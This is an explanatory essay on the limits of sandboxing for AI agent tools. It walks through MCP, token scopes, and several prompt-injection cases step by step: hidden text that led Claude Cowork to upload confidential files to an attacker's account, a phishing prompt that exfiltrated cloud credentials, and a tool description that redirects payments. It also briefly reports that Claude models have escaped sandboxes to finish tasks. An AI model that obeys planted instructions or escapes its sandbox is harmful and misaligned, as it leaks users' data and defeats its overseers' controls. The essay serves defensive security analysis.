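# Why sandboxing cannot stop misuse of access granted to agent tools

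## What does a sandbox around an agent's tool control?

Sandboxing means running a program inside a boundary that limits the files, processes and network addresses it can reach. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine can enforce this boundary. Engineers have long sandboxed code they do not fully trust, and the makers of AI agents now sandbox the programs an agent uses to act.

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that an ordinary program runs at the model's request, such as reading a file, querying a database, or sending an email. The model requests a tool call, receives the result as text, and repeats this until it can answer the user. Because tools act on real files and accounts, an agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* considers how likely a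 failure is separately from how much damage it could do, and sandboxes limit the damage.

A tool server is a program that offers functions an agent can call. Agents usually reach tool servers over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

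### The path of one request

Suppose a developer keeps code on GitHub, a hosting service where each project lives in a repository, public or private, and where people report bugs as numbered "issues". The developer types: "Read issue 12 in my billing repository and tell me what is wrong." The sentence sets off this chain:

1. The host receives the sentence. The host is the application on the developer's screen, such as Claude Desktop or Claude Code. It has already asked each connected tool server for its list of tools, which gives every tool a name, a plain-language description and a format for its arguments.
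2. The host sends the conversation and the tool list to the model. The model replies with a short structured text that names a tool, `issue_read`, and fills in the owner, the repository and the issue number.
3. An interpreter inside the host reads that text and prepares the call.
4. The client, a component that the host creates for each server, sends the call to the tool server as a `tools/call` message.
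5. The tool server turns the call into a web request to GitHub's API, the interface that GitHub offers to other programs, and attaches the developer's token, a secret string that GitHub accepts as proof of authorization.
6. GitHub checks the token and returns the text of the issue. The reply travels back through the server and the client to the host, which adds it to the conversation and runs the model again.

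The model therefore never calls GitHub itself. Adam, Lu and colleagues point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026) that the model only produces text, and that the interpreter, an ordinary deterministic program, performs the call. The model still chooses which call to make. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can choose and invoke them based on its own reading of the conversation, although the same page recommends that a human always be able to refuse.

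The tool server receives little of the conversation. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full history stays with the host, and no server should be able to read it or see into other servers. In the example, the server receives three or four arguments but not the developer's reason for wanting the issue.

A local tool server runs on the user's machine, exchanges messages with the host over standard input and output, and holds the access token. It should take its credentials from its environment, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). In practice, the user puts the token in an environment variable, a named value that the server can read when it starts, so neither the model nor the conversation needs to contain it.

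With a remote tool server, the client instead obtains a token, typically after the user consents in a browser, and sends it with every request. The server must check that the token was meant for it and must not pass it on. If the server needs to use another service, it needs a different credential. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) notes that MCP leaves the mechanism for this to whoever builds the server.

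### What the boundary checks

A program can compute on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Sandboxes enforce many of their restrictions when a program makes these calls. On Linux, a facility called seccomp filters system calls, so a sandbox can block the kinds a program never needs.

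A sandbox controls access to files through path rules and mounts. A path rule might let a program write inside the project folder and nowhere else. A mount makes a folder of the host machine visible inside the sandbox, and the program cannot see anything the user has not mounted. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. A symbolic link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the sandbox has to resolve the link before it checks the path.

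Limiting where an agent can write also helps keep an attacker's code from running outside the sandbox. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security testers, treats a block on writes outside the workspace as mandatory. A shell's start-up script, for instance, runs automatically the next time the user opens a terminal, so an attacker who can edit it can run code outside the sandbox. For the same reason, the guidance says the agent's own configuration files should be off limits, wherever they are.

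Process rules keep a program from escaping the sandbox by starting another program. A host application can inspect a command before it runs, but can no longer monitor what happens once the command starts a second program. An operating-system sandbox also covers the second program and any further programs it starts, as NVIDIA explains in arguing for controls at this level.

Network rules limit which destinations a sandboxed program may contact, and the list of permitted destinations is called an egress allowlist. Sandboxes commonly enforce it by sending all outbound traffic through a proxy, a relay that drops traffic to any destination not on the list. NVIDIA also recommends restricting domain-name lookups to trusted servers, since a program can hide outgoing data in the names it looks up.

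These checks stop many attacks. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin course slides, includes an example of a code change with a hidden instruction for an agent to upload the user's private login key. A file rule blocks the read because the key is outside the project, and a network rule blocks the upload because the receiving host is not on the list of allowed hosts. Either rule is enough to prevent the theft, even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

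The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much stands between the confined program and the host's kernel.

| Kind | What it adds | Kernel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | Rules on programs that run directly on the user's machine | Shared with the host | Claude Code's sandbox: writes only in the workspace, no network by default |
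| Container (such as Docker) | A separate file system and process list | Shared with the host | GitHub's tool server |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, that handles system calls | Host kernel behind the second one | Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers for claude.ai |
| Virtual machine | A complete guest system | Its own | Code that Claude Cowork runs on the user's desktop |

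If a sandbox shares a kernel with its host, a flaw in that kernel can let confined code take over the whole machine. NVIDIA therefore prefers full virtualization and ranks gVisor between it and the options that share a kernel outright. This ranking is about how hard the boundary is to break. A virtual machine with a mounted folder and an open network destination still gives the same access to both as a container would.

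Two qualifications apply to all four kinds. First, a sandbox around a whole tool server usually has a single fixed policy, which Adam and colleagues say adapts badly when what the user wants changes from one call to the next. Second, an agent can have a sandbox while its tool servers run outside it with access to the user's machine. NVIDIA finds that many products confine only shell commands and start local tool servers unconfined. Anthropic deliberately moved local tool servers out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine updated, and some had to talk to databases on the host.

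### Tokens and scopes

GitHub shows strangers only public information. To read a private issue or propose a change to the code, a program needs a token to prove that it acts for someone with the right to do so. A tool server without a token would be safe, but it couldn't do most of what developers want from it.

A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers. On GitHub, a scope never gives a program more access than the user already has, but it can give nearly as much. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope gives read and write access to code in public and private repositories, and also covers collaborators, invitations and webhooks (automatic notices that GitHub sends to an outside address when something happens in a repository). Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, `delete_repo`. When a request arrives, the service compares the token's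 scopes with those the operation requires, and refuses the request if they do not match.

Scopes can be coarse. GitHub's older "classic" tokens reach every repository that the user can reach and, according to GitHub (2022), may never expire. Their replacement, the fine-grained token, has more than 50 permissions, each of which the user sets to no access, read, or read and write, so a token can be limited to reading issues. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, classic tokens are less secure, but some features still work only with them, such as covering several organizations with one token.

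A tool's granted access is everything it can do with the tokens, files and open connections its owner deliberately gave it. Some designs keep a tool's token outside the sandbox and have a trusted helper attach it to outgoing requests. Code inside the sandbox then cannot copy the token, but it can still send requests that carry the token's authority.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives the user's request and everything it later reads as one continuous context, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from data. In the direct form, the attacker controls the prompt itself, for instance by persuading a user to paste it. In the indirect form, the attacker writes into something the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email, a file in a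 repository, or the output of a tool. Step 6 of the request above allows indirect injection, since a stranger may have written the issue if the repository is public. UT Austin groups prompt injection with SQL injection in an old family of bugs in which software acts on untrusted input.

An attacker who wrote the tool server doesn't need to manipulate the model, because the attacker's code already runs in the same environment as the access token.

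### A GitHub server in a container

The developer in the example runs GitHub's own tool server (GitHub, 2026). The instructions for the June 2026 version give a single command that starts the server in a Docker container, passes in the token as an environment variable and mounts no host folders. The command includes no egress allowlist, so suppose the developer adds one that permits connections only to GitHub's API. The token is a classic one with the `repo` scope, so it covers all the developer's public and private repositories. This scope is a reasonable choice, since GitHub's notes on token security list `repo` among the minimum scopes.

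This sandbox is stricter than many in real installations. The server cannot read the developer's documents or login keys, see other programs on the laptop, or connect to any machine but GitHub's.

Inside the boundary, the tools that the server offers the model by default include `issue_read`, `get_file_contents`, `create_pull_request` (which proposes a change to the code), `merge_pull_request` and `delete_file`. GitHub lists the same required scope, `repo`, for all of them, so a classic token that lets the server read a private issue also lets it delete a file. No tool deletes a whole repository, and the token lacks the scope for it.

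Someone who steers the model can use only the tools on the list, but someone who controls the server's code can use everything the token covers, including webhooks, for which the list has no tool. According to the NSA, users give this server blanket access, so its tools may read and write across private and public repositories instead of having narrow permissions for particular ones.

A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a tool can reach, but it does not control how the tool uses the access its owner deliberately gave it. An attacker who steers the agent, or who wrote the tool, can therefore use that access to delete or leak data or make payments without escaping the sandbox.

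## Why can a sandbox not tell a harmful request from a permitted one?

A sandbox applies its rules to what it can observe, such as a file's path, the kind of system call, or a connection's destination. Whether a request does harm often depends on other facts, such as what it would make a remote service do and who wanted it done. Even a sandbox with no bugs can therefore fail to tell a harmful request from a permitted one.

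1. A sandbox allows or blocks a request according to what it can observe about that request.
2. If two requests look the same to the sandbox, it must allow both or block both.
3. The user's task needs one of the two, so the sandbox must allow that one.
4. The sandbox therefore allows the other one too.

Let O(r) be everything the sandbox can observe about a request r, and let its policy be a function f that turns each observation into "allow" or "block". If O(r₁) = O(r₂), then f(O(r₁)) = f(O(r₂)). If the task needs r₁, a policy that lets the task go ahead must allow r₁, so it also allows r₂, even if r₂ is harmful.

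A sandbox can also keep a record of the session, which lets it cap the number of requests or cut off access after an hour. O(r) then includes that record, but an attacker who stays within the limits still gets through. *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes an authorization layer for agents, makes the same point about tokens. Expiry dates and rate limits restrict when and how often a program can use a token, but they cannot distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limits.

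The argument fails in two situations. If the harmful and permitted requests differ in something the sandbox observes, a rule can separate them. If the task needs neither request, the sandbox can block both. Most of the successes of sandboxing come from these two situations.

### Three requests to GitHub

The container in the running example can connect only to GitHub's API, and the server inside it holds a classic token with the `repo` scope. The table compares the developer's request to read issue 12 with two harmful requests from the same server. One opens a pull request in a public repository and fills it with text from a private repository, and the other deletes the billing repository.

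| Request | Visible to the sandbox | Visible to GitHub | How a program can make it | Result with this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read issue 12 | Encrypted connection to GitHub's API | A read of issue 12 in the billing repository | `issue_read` tool | GitHub returns the issue |
| Open a pull request that contains private text | Encrypted connection to GitHub's API | A new pull request in a public repository, with its full text | `create_pull_request` tool | GitHub publishes the text |
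| Delete the billing repository | Encrypted connection to GitHub's API | An order to delete the repository | Direct API call only | GitHub refuses, because the token lacks the `delete_repo` scope |

The second column is the same in every row because the server connects to GitHub over HTTPS, which encrypts the operation, the repository name and the text. A system-call filter can detect that the server wrote bytes to an open connection. The egress proxy can record the host name, the time and the number of bytes. None of the three requests opens a file on the laptop or starts another program.

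Ross McKerchar recommends alerts for large outbound transfers in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos. Such an alert can catch bulk theft, but it would miss a stolen password, which takes up only a few dozen bytes. It could also flag a legitimate upload, such as a developer pushing a week's work to GitHub.

An attacker who steers the model can carry out the leak in the second row using only tools that GitHub provides. `get_file_contents` reads the private text. `create_branch` and `create_or_update_file` make the branch and the change that a pull request needs. `create_pull_request` then accepts a free-text description, which can include the private text. A stranger can put the instructions for all of this in an issue.

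The server has no tool for deleting a repository. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repositories*, a program must send a DELETE request that names the owner and the repository, and the user must have admin access to that repository. A model that can only pick from the server's tools cannot send this request, but the server's own code can, as can an agent that has both a command line and the token.

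GitHub therefore refused the request in the third row because the token lacked the `delete_repo` scope, not because of the container. If the developer had added that scope, the request would have left the container in the same way and GitHub would have carried it out. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* warns that deletion permanently removes team permissions, and that deleting a private repository also deletes all its forks, the copies other people have made of it. Some deleted repositories can be restored within 90 days.

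Fine-grained tokens can have the same problem. To create a repository in an organization, such a token needs write access to the "Administration" permission, which also allows it to delete repositories and make private ones public. A developer who wants the server's `create_repository` tool to work for an organization has to grant those two powers as well.

GitHub can distinguish the three operations, but it cannot determine why a request was made. A developer who decides to publish part of a private project also copies private text into a public pull request, using the same token and account. *AgentCap* notes that an injected instruction need not bypass any authorization check, because the agent chooses its calls while it holds credentials that often stay valid for a whole session. Reviewing the log afterwards doesn't help much either. According to Anthropic, when a poisoned tool result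 has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows a successful, authorized API call.

The same problem arises in tests of AI models' hacking skills, where a model may attack a simulated target but must leave real systems alone. An attack on one can be identical to an attack on the other. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, states that "network reachability alone does not encode authorization". It adds that a written statement of scope does not constrain a program until someone turns it into identities, routes, permissions and executable policy.

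### The Claude Cowork leak

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security firm PromptArmor showed how to get files out of it. Cowork's virtual machine has an egress allowlist that blocks almost all of the internet, but the list has to include api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the attack in these steps:

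1. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential real-estate files.
2. The user adds a Word document from the internet. It poses as a "skill", a file of instructions that helps Claude with a particular kind of task. It also contains instructions in tiny white letters on a white background.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyze the files with the help of the skill, and Claude reads the hidden instructions.
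4. Claude follows them and uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage. For this it uses an API key, a token for Anthropic's API, that the attacker included in the hidden text.
5. The file arrives in the attacker's own Anthropic account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it. In the demonstration it contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

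Cowork never asked the user for approval. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku. In a second test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 read a malicious guide to integrating a new tool, then sent customer records out by the same route. PromptArmor says the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the weakness in the claude.ai chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing it. On 14 January the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the attack a creative workaround for the domain list.

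Anthropic later published its own account, which agrees on the mechanism. The egress proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its allowlist. The company wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", but it also named its custom allowlist proxy as the piece that failed. Both statements are fair, because the proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule could not distinguish Cowork's normal traffic from an upload to a stranger's account when both went to api.anthropic.com.

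Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of access to every function the destination offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing api.anthropic.com also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. By the same reasoning, an allowlist entry for GitHub's API permits every operation in GitHub's reference manual, and only the token limits which of them the agent can perform.

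To fix the leak, Anthropic placed a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept all traffic to the company's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere.

### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

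One objection is that perhaps the first sandbox was just not good enough. The fix seems to support this, because the leak went through the sandbox's proxy and stopped after Anthropic improved the proxy.

The case does not support the objection if a better sandbox means one that is harder to break out of, because nothing broke out. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machine), seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable across its products. Stronger isolation can also give defenders less information. Companies that tried Cowork found that their endpoint detection software, which watches programs on employees' computers for signs of attack, could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

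Even full visibility would not have been enough to tell a harmful request from a permitted one. McKerchar points out that endpoint detection registers what a program does but not what anyone intended. If an agent is following a legitimate instruction and deletes the wrong folder, nothing about the command itself is malicious.

A better sandbox could also mean one that examines requests more closely, as Anthropic's new proxy does. The proxy has to read the contents of an encrypted request, find the token in it, and compare that token with the one issued to this virtual machine. Anthropic thus enlarged O(r) until the good request and the bad one no longer looked alike. But deciding whether a request comes from someone entitled to make it is authorization, even when the program that decides runs inside a sandbox.

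The objection is true if the whole arrangement counts as a sandbox, but that is mostly a matter of definition. The general-purpose parts of a sandbox treat every program and destination alike, while a check like Anthropic's depends on details of one particular service: where its requests carry the token, which headers are dangerous, and which token belongs to which session. Someone still has to write and maintain such a check for each service on the allowlist.

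The check also has to run where the relevant facts are available. Anthropic put its proxy in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other API customers. The attacker's key was valid, and the upload looked ordinary from the server. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

Anthropic could close this leak with a simple check that compared tokens, because the attacker had to supply a key from outside the session. If Claude had uploaded the same file with the session's own token, the file would presumably have stayed out of the attacker's account.

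Checking whose token a request carries would not be enough for GitHub. In the second row of the table, the request that leaks private text correctly carries the developer's own token. One GitHub account can hold private repositories and also write where strangers can read, so data can leak without any change of identity. To catch this, a proxy would have to check the arguments of each call to identify the operation and the target repository, and use a record of where the data came from to determine that the text came from somewhere private.

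### Keeping the token outside the sandbox

A token inside a sandbox gives an attacker one more thing to steal. In the running example, the token is stored in an environment variable that the server's code can read. A malicious version of the server could post the token in a public GitHub issue, even though GitHub is the only site the server can reach.

Many designs therefore keep the token out of the sandbox, a pattern McKerchar calls credential isolation. The agent calls a tool by name, and a separate process or network proxy fetches the token from a vault, attaches it to the request and returns only a cleaned-up response. If the developer in the example adopted this design, the GitHub server would send its requests without a token, and a proxy outside the container would add it.

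This does prevent theft, whether by a malicious author, an injected instruction or a model taking a shortcut. The benefit is considerable, because a stolen token can be used from any computer while it is valid. Without a copy, an attacker can act only through the proxy and only while the proxy is running. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower rights, which lasts for one session and can be revoked separately.

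However, an attacker can still use the token without learning it, because the proxy adds the token to every request it forwards. The request to read issue 12 and the pull request containing the private text both carry the developer's authority.

A careless version of the design can leak the token. The agent still writes each request, including its address, so if the proxy attaches the token to every request, a hijacked agent can send one to the attacker's server and the proxy will include the token. The proxy therefore has to send each token only to the service that issued it.

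McKerchar's next pattern, the sealed tool endpoint, goes further by preventing the agent from writing network requests. The agent can only choose a tool and fill in its parameters, and a separate broker makes the call in a fixed format. McKerchar could not find a project that offers the whole pattern. The pattern would rule out the direct API call that deletes a repository, as long as nobody defines a tool for that, but it would still allow `create_pull_request` with the wrong text. McKerchar acknowledges that a compromised agent "doesn't need a secret to abuse an API".

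### What a sandbox does stop

A sandbox can stop some attacks that the model fails to stop, because those attacks need a file or a destination that the task does not. In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt came ready to paste in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something. It included routine set-up steps, but it also told Claude to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud login credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

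This was a direct injection, since the instructions came from the user. Anthropic's defenses in the model rely on what the user appears to want, and the user had typed this request. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. The company concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped the transfer, through a network rule that blocks it whatever the intent and a file rule that prevents access to the credentials.

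The count comes from a single prompt, so it is not a success rate for phishing in general, but the reasoning about the defenses does not depend on it. A set-up task needs neither the cloud credentials nor a connection to an unknown server, so a sandbox can block both without interfering with the task. However, Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default and denies network access, so with those settings the network rule alone would have to stop the theft. If the attacker had picked an address on the allowlist, as in the Cowork case, only a rule against reading the credentials could have stopped it.

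Such rules also depend on the agent staying inside the sandbox. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, though no one had asked them to escape.

#### Malicious servers in a container

A sandbox can also confine a tool server whose author is hostile. MCP servers often run as ordinary programs with all the user's rights. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentBound, a system that restricts them. Each server comes with a manifest, modelled on Android app permissions, that lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files, running commands and making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user narrows these to specific ones, such as access to a particular folder or web address. A container then blocks everything else.

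The researchers tried this on one malicious server of their own, four servers from a public collection of attacks, and ten from a public security challenge, one of which they set aside as too artificial. The results show where the boundary helps:

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server reads the user's SSH key (a login key for other machines) and sends it out | Blocked | The container has no access to the key file. With the key readable but the network closed, the server got the key and could not send it |
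| A maps server and a weather server switch from the real service to an attacker's address | Blocked | The new address is not on the list |
| Challenge servers misuse files or the command line | Blocked | The manifest does not include that access |
| A clock server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Missed | The payment goes through a permitted endpoint, with a different recipient |
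| An attacker exploits an SQL injection flaw in a WeChat server | Missed | The flaw is in how the server handles its own queries |
| Two challenge servers inject prompts into the model | Missed | The attack targets the model and not the server's surroundings |

The clock server is the clearest example of misused access. Its tool only reports the time and does nothing that would break a sandbox rule. But its description, which the model reads along with every other tool's, contains an instruction to send any transfer made with a separate wallet tool to the attacker's address. The model then calls the legitimate wallet tool with that address, and the wallet server sends the money there through the endpoint it always contacts.

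Bühler and colleagues count nine attacks on the server's environment and report that AgentBound prevented all nine. They list the clock server as the only attack that got through, but their count excludes what they call generic attacks. With the SQL injection and the two prompt injections included, four attacks got through. With so few servers, we can't infer much from these proportions about attacks in general. The researchers also wrote or checked every manifest themselves, and a tester who knew the experiment approved the permissions, whereas a hurried user might approve more.

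The protection at least caused little delay, as the container added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few hundred milliseconds to server startup.

In a larger part of the study, language models wrote manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network connections and 79.6% needed to read environment variables, where local servers usually find their tokens. At least 62% therefore needed both. Environment variables also hold harmless settings, so not all of these servers hold a token. Still, the results suggest that a correct manifest for most popular servers has to allow outgoing connections and may also have to expose a token, and an attacker can misuse both.

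Getting the manifests right also takes some human effort. The researchers sent 96 of them to the servers' developers and reported that 80.9% were correct. Most developers never replied, so that figure is based on about 21 clear answers, 17 of them favorable. One developer objected that the manifest let the server read environment variables in general instead of naming the few it uses.

#### Tools that read the wrong files

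A server that isn't malicious can still have a flaw that lets an attacker make a tool disclose files outside its stated purpose. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this flaw in local MCP servers in *My Credentials, Please*. They define Reach(t) as the set of file accesses an attacker can cause by influencing the arguments of a tool t, and B(t) as the set of accesses that the tool's description and configuration justify. The tool has the flaw when Reach(t) includes an access that is not in B(t).

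Two of the examples come from Anthropic's server for Git, the version-control program. The tool `git_add` prepares a file for the next saved version of a project and copies its contents into Git's database. The tool did not check that the file belonged to the project, so an attacker who could influence the file name could make it copy a credentials file from elsewhere on the computer. The next request to show pending changes would then return that file's contents to the agent. Anthropic fixed this by having the tool use Git's own command, which refuses files from outside the project.

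The second tool, `git_init`, which Anthropic later removed, created a new repository in any folder where the user could write. An attacker could use it to turn the folder with the user's SSH keys into a repository, and the server's other tools would then treat the keys as ordinary project files. Checking that later requests stayed inside the repository would not help, because the keys would be inside it.

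Path rules handle both flaws well. The agent's call looks like routine version control, but when the server opens a credentials file outside the project, the kernel receives the file's real path. The sandbox can refuse the request because that path distinguishes it from a permitted one.

To look for such flaws at scale, Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 that they could run. Of those, 787 (16.4%) showed signs of file access although that was not their main purpose. Such signs only justify a closer look, since a server that stores notes, for example, may have good reason to write files.

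The researchers used three tests to confirm each flaw. Without a sandbox, the malicious request had to succeed, usually by returning a secret they had planted outside the tool's proper area. With a sandbox, a normal request had to work and the malicious request had to fail. They confirmed 150 cases this way, and in 144 of them the attacker only had to supply a plain file path.

The tests show that, for each of these tools, some set of path rules blocks the tested attack and leaves a normal request working. The total of 150 can't be read as a success rate, because a case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox contained it. The researchers worked out the proper area for each tool partly with a language model, and they did not measure how often the model got that area right.

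A sandbox can at best shrink Reach(t) until it fits inside B(t). If the developer has left a file of passwords in the project folder, even the strictest of these policies lets `git_add` read it, because the tool's job is to read files in that folder.

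## What is a confused deputy, and is a hijacked agent one?

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who should not have that authority. The Git server that copied a credentials file for an attacker is an example, since it had a right to the file that the attacker lacked. Security engineers have known this pattern since 1988 and have a well-studied remedy for it. Many now also use the term when an attacker steers an agent, but the remedy applies only to the extent that the two problems are alike.

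### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler track which language features people used and write the statistics to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

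The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers having the compiler check file names, and finds something wrong with every version of the check:

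- The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output to another directory.
- It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Someone with legitimate access to SYSX might also want output there.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the programmers might have to change the compiler whenever someone added another.

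The debugging code was correct until the engineers added the license to support a different feature. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the rights of the user who ran it, and the license gave it rights over SYSX. It should have used the license to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but its programmers had no way to specify which authority to use in a request to open a file.

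Tymshare first added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then try to open (SYSX)BILL with only the user's authority, and the system would refuse. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority over things other than files. There was no obvious way to extend the call to these cases. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

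He settled on capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorizes its use. The operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output supplies one for the output file. The compiler writes to each file using the capability it was given for it, and never handles a file name. A user with no right to write to (SYSX)BILL has no capability for that file to hand over, and so cannot direct the compiler to write there.

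Unix has something close to this. When a user redirects a program's output to a file, the command shell opens the file with the user's rights and passes the program an open connection to it, called a file descriptor. The program can then write to the file without needing its name.

### Access lists and ambient authority

Most operating systems instead use access control lists, which record who may do what with each file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro explain in *Capability Myths Demolished* why such lists invite Hardy's problem. In a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, an access list is one column, stored with the resource, and a list of capabilities is one row, held by the program. Because both come from the same table, many people thought the two designs were equivalent.

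Under access lists, a program refers to a file by a name that carries no authority, and the system then checks whether the program has the right to use the file. The name and the right can therefore come from different people, as at Tymshare, where the user supplied the name and the operators supplied the right. A capability combines the two, so anyone who can refer to a resource through a capability also has the right to use that resource.

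Miller and colleagues call authority "ambient" when a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When a Unix program opens a file by name, it presents no credential for that file, and the request either succeeds or fails. If a program cannot identify which authority it is using, it has no way to reserve each one for its proper purpose.

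The GitHub token in the running example works similarly from the agent's side. A tool call names a repository, and the server attaches the same token whichever repository that is. The model never has to specify which of the developer's rights it is using or on whose behalf.

Removing ambient authority does not guarantee safety, though. Miller and colleagues describe a person who walks up to a door and tries every key on a ring, which throws away the benefit of having distinct keys. A program has to keep track of what each authority is for, which they compare to labelling each key as it arrives.

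### The web's version

Web browsers have the same weakness. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Suppose a bank's website identifies a logged-in customer by a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser. The customer then opens the attacker's page, which makes the browser send the bank a transfer order. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the bank treats the order as the customer's.

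In *Succour to the Confused Deputy*, Jagadeesan, Pitcher and Riely (2012) treat the browser as a deputy that acts for both the user and the code on web pages, and ask whether a deputy should be allowed to add its own capabilities to any request that someone else initiates. The page chooses the address a request goes to, and the browser adds the user's cookie for that address. A common defense is for the bank to put a random secret value in its transfer form and reject orders without it. The attacker's page does not have the value, so the cookie alone is no longer enough.

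### Three uses of the term for agents

Writers on agent security apply "confused deputy" to at least three situations, and a defense against one can be useless against another.

One is an agent that has rights its user lacks. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the term this way. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused-deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for which

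(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs that access for administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee has used the agent's access to get data they aren't allowed to read. This is close to Hardy's case, in which the compiler could write to the billing file and the user could not. The fix is to have the agent act with the permissions of whoever is asking.

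"Confused deputy" can also mean a hijacked agent, which has only the user's own rights but uses them as a third party's text directs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this case as "confused deputy" and explains it as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, likewise refers to a "classic confused deputy".

Siu and colleagues treat this case separately and call it indirect prompt injection. Their definition requires both an instruction from an unauthenticated source and a resulting action that does not serve the user's goal. The first condition is not enough alone, because a cooking agent may properly follow a website recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. The definition does not mention any difference between the user's rights and the agent's.

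The running example has no such gap. The developer is allowed to read the billing repository and post in public ones, and GitHub never gives a token more access than its owner has. GitHub therefore already applies the fix for the salary case, but an issue filed by a stranger can still make the agent publish private code.

The term also covers a server that lets one client program benefit from consent the user gave to another. The fault is in how the server handles authorization, so it can occur without a language model making a mistake.

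| Situation | Who lacks the right | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has more rights than its user | The user | An employee obtains salaries through a company agent | Checking the user's own rights |
| A third party's text directs the agent | The author of the text | A stranger's issue leads to the publication of private code | A check of whose rights the agent has does not help |
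| A client uses consent meant for another client | The client's operator | An attacker's program gets in through a server the user has approved | Asking for consent for each client |

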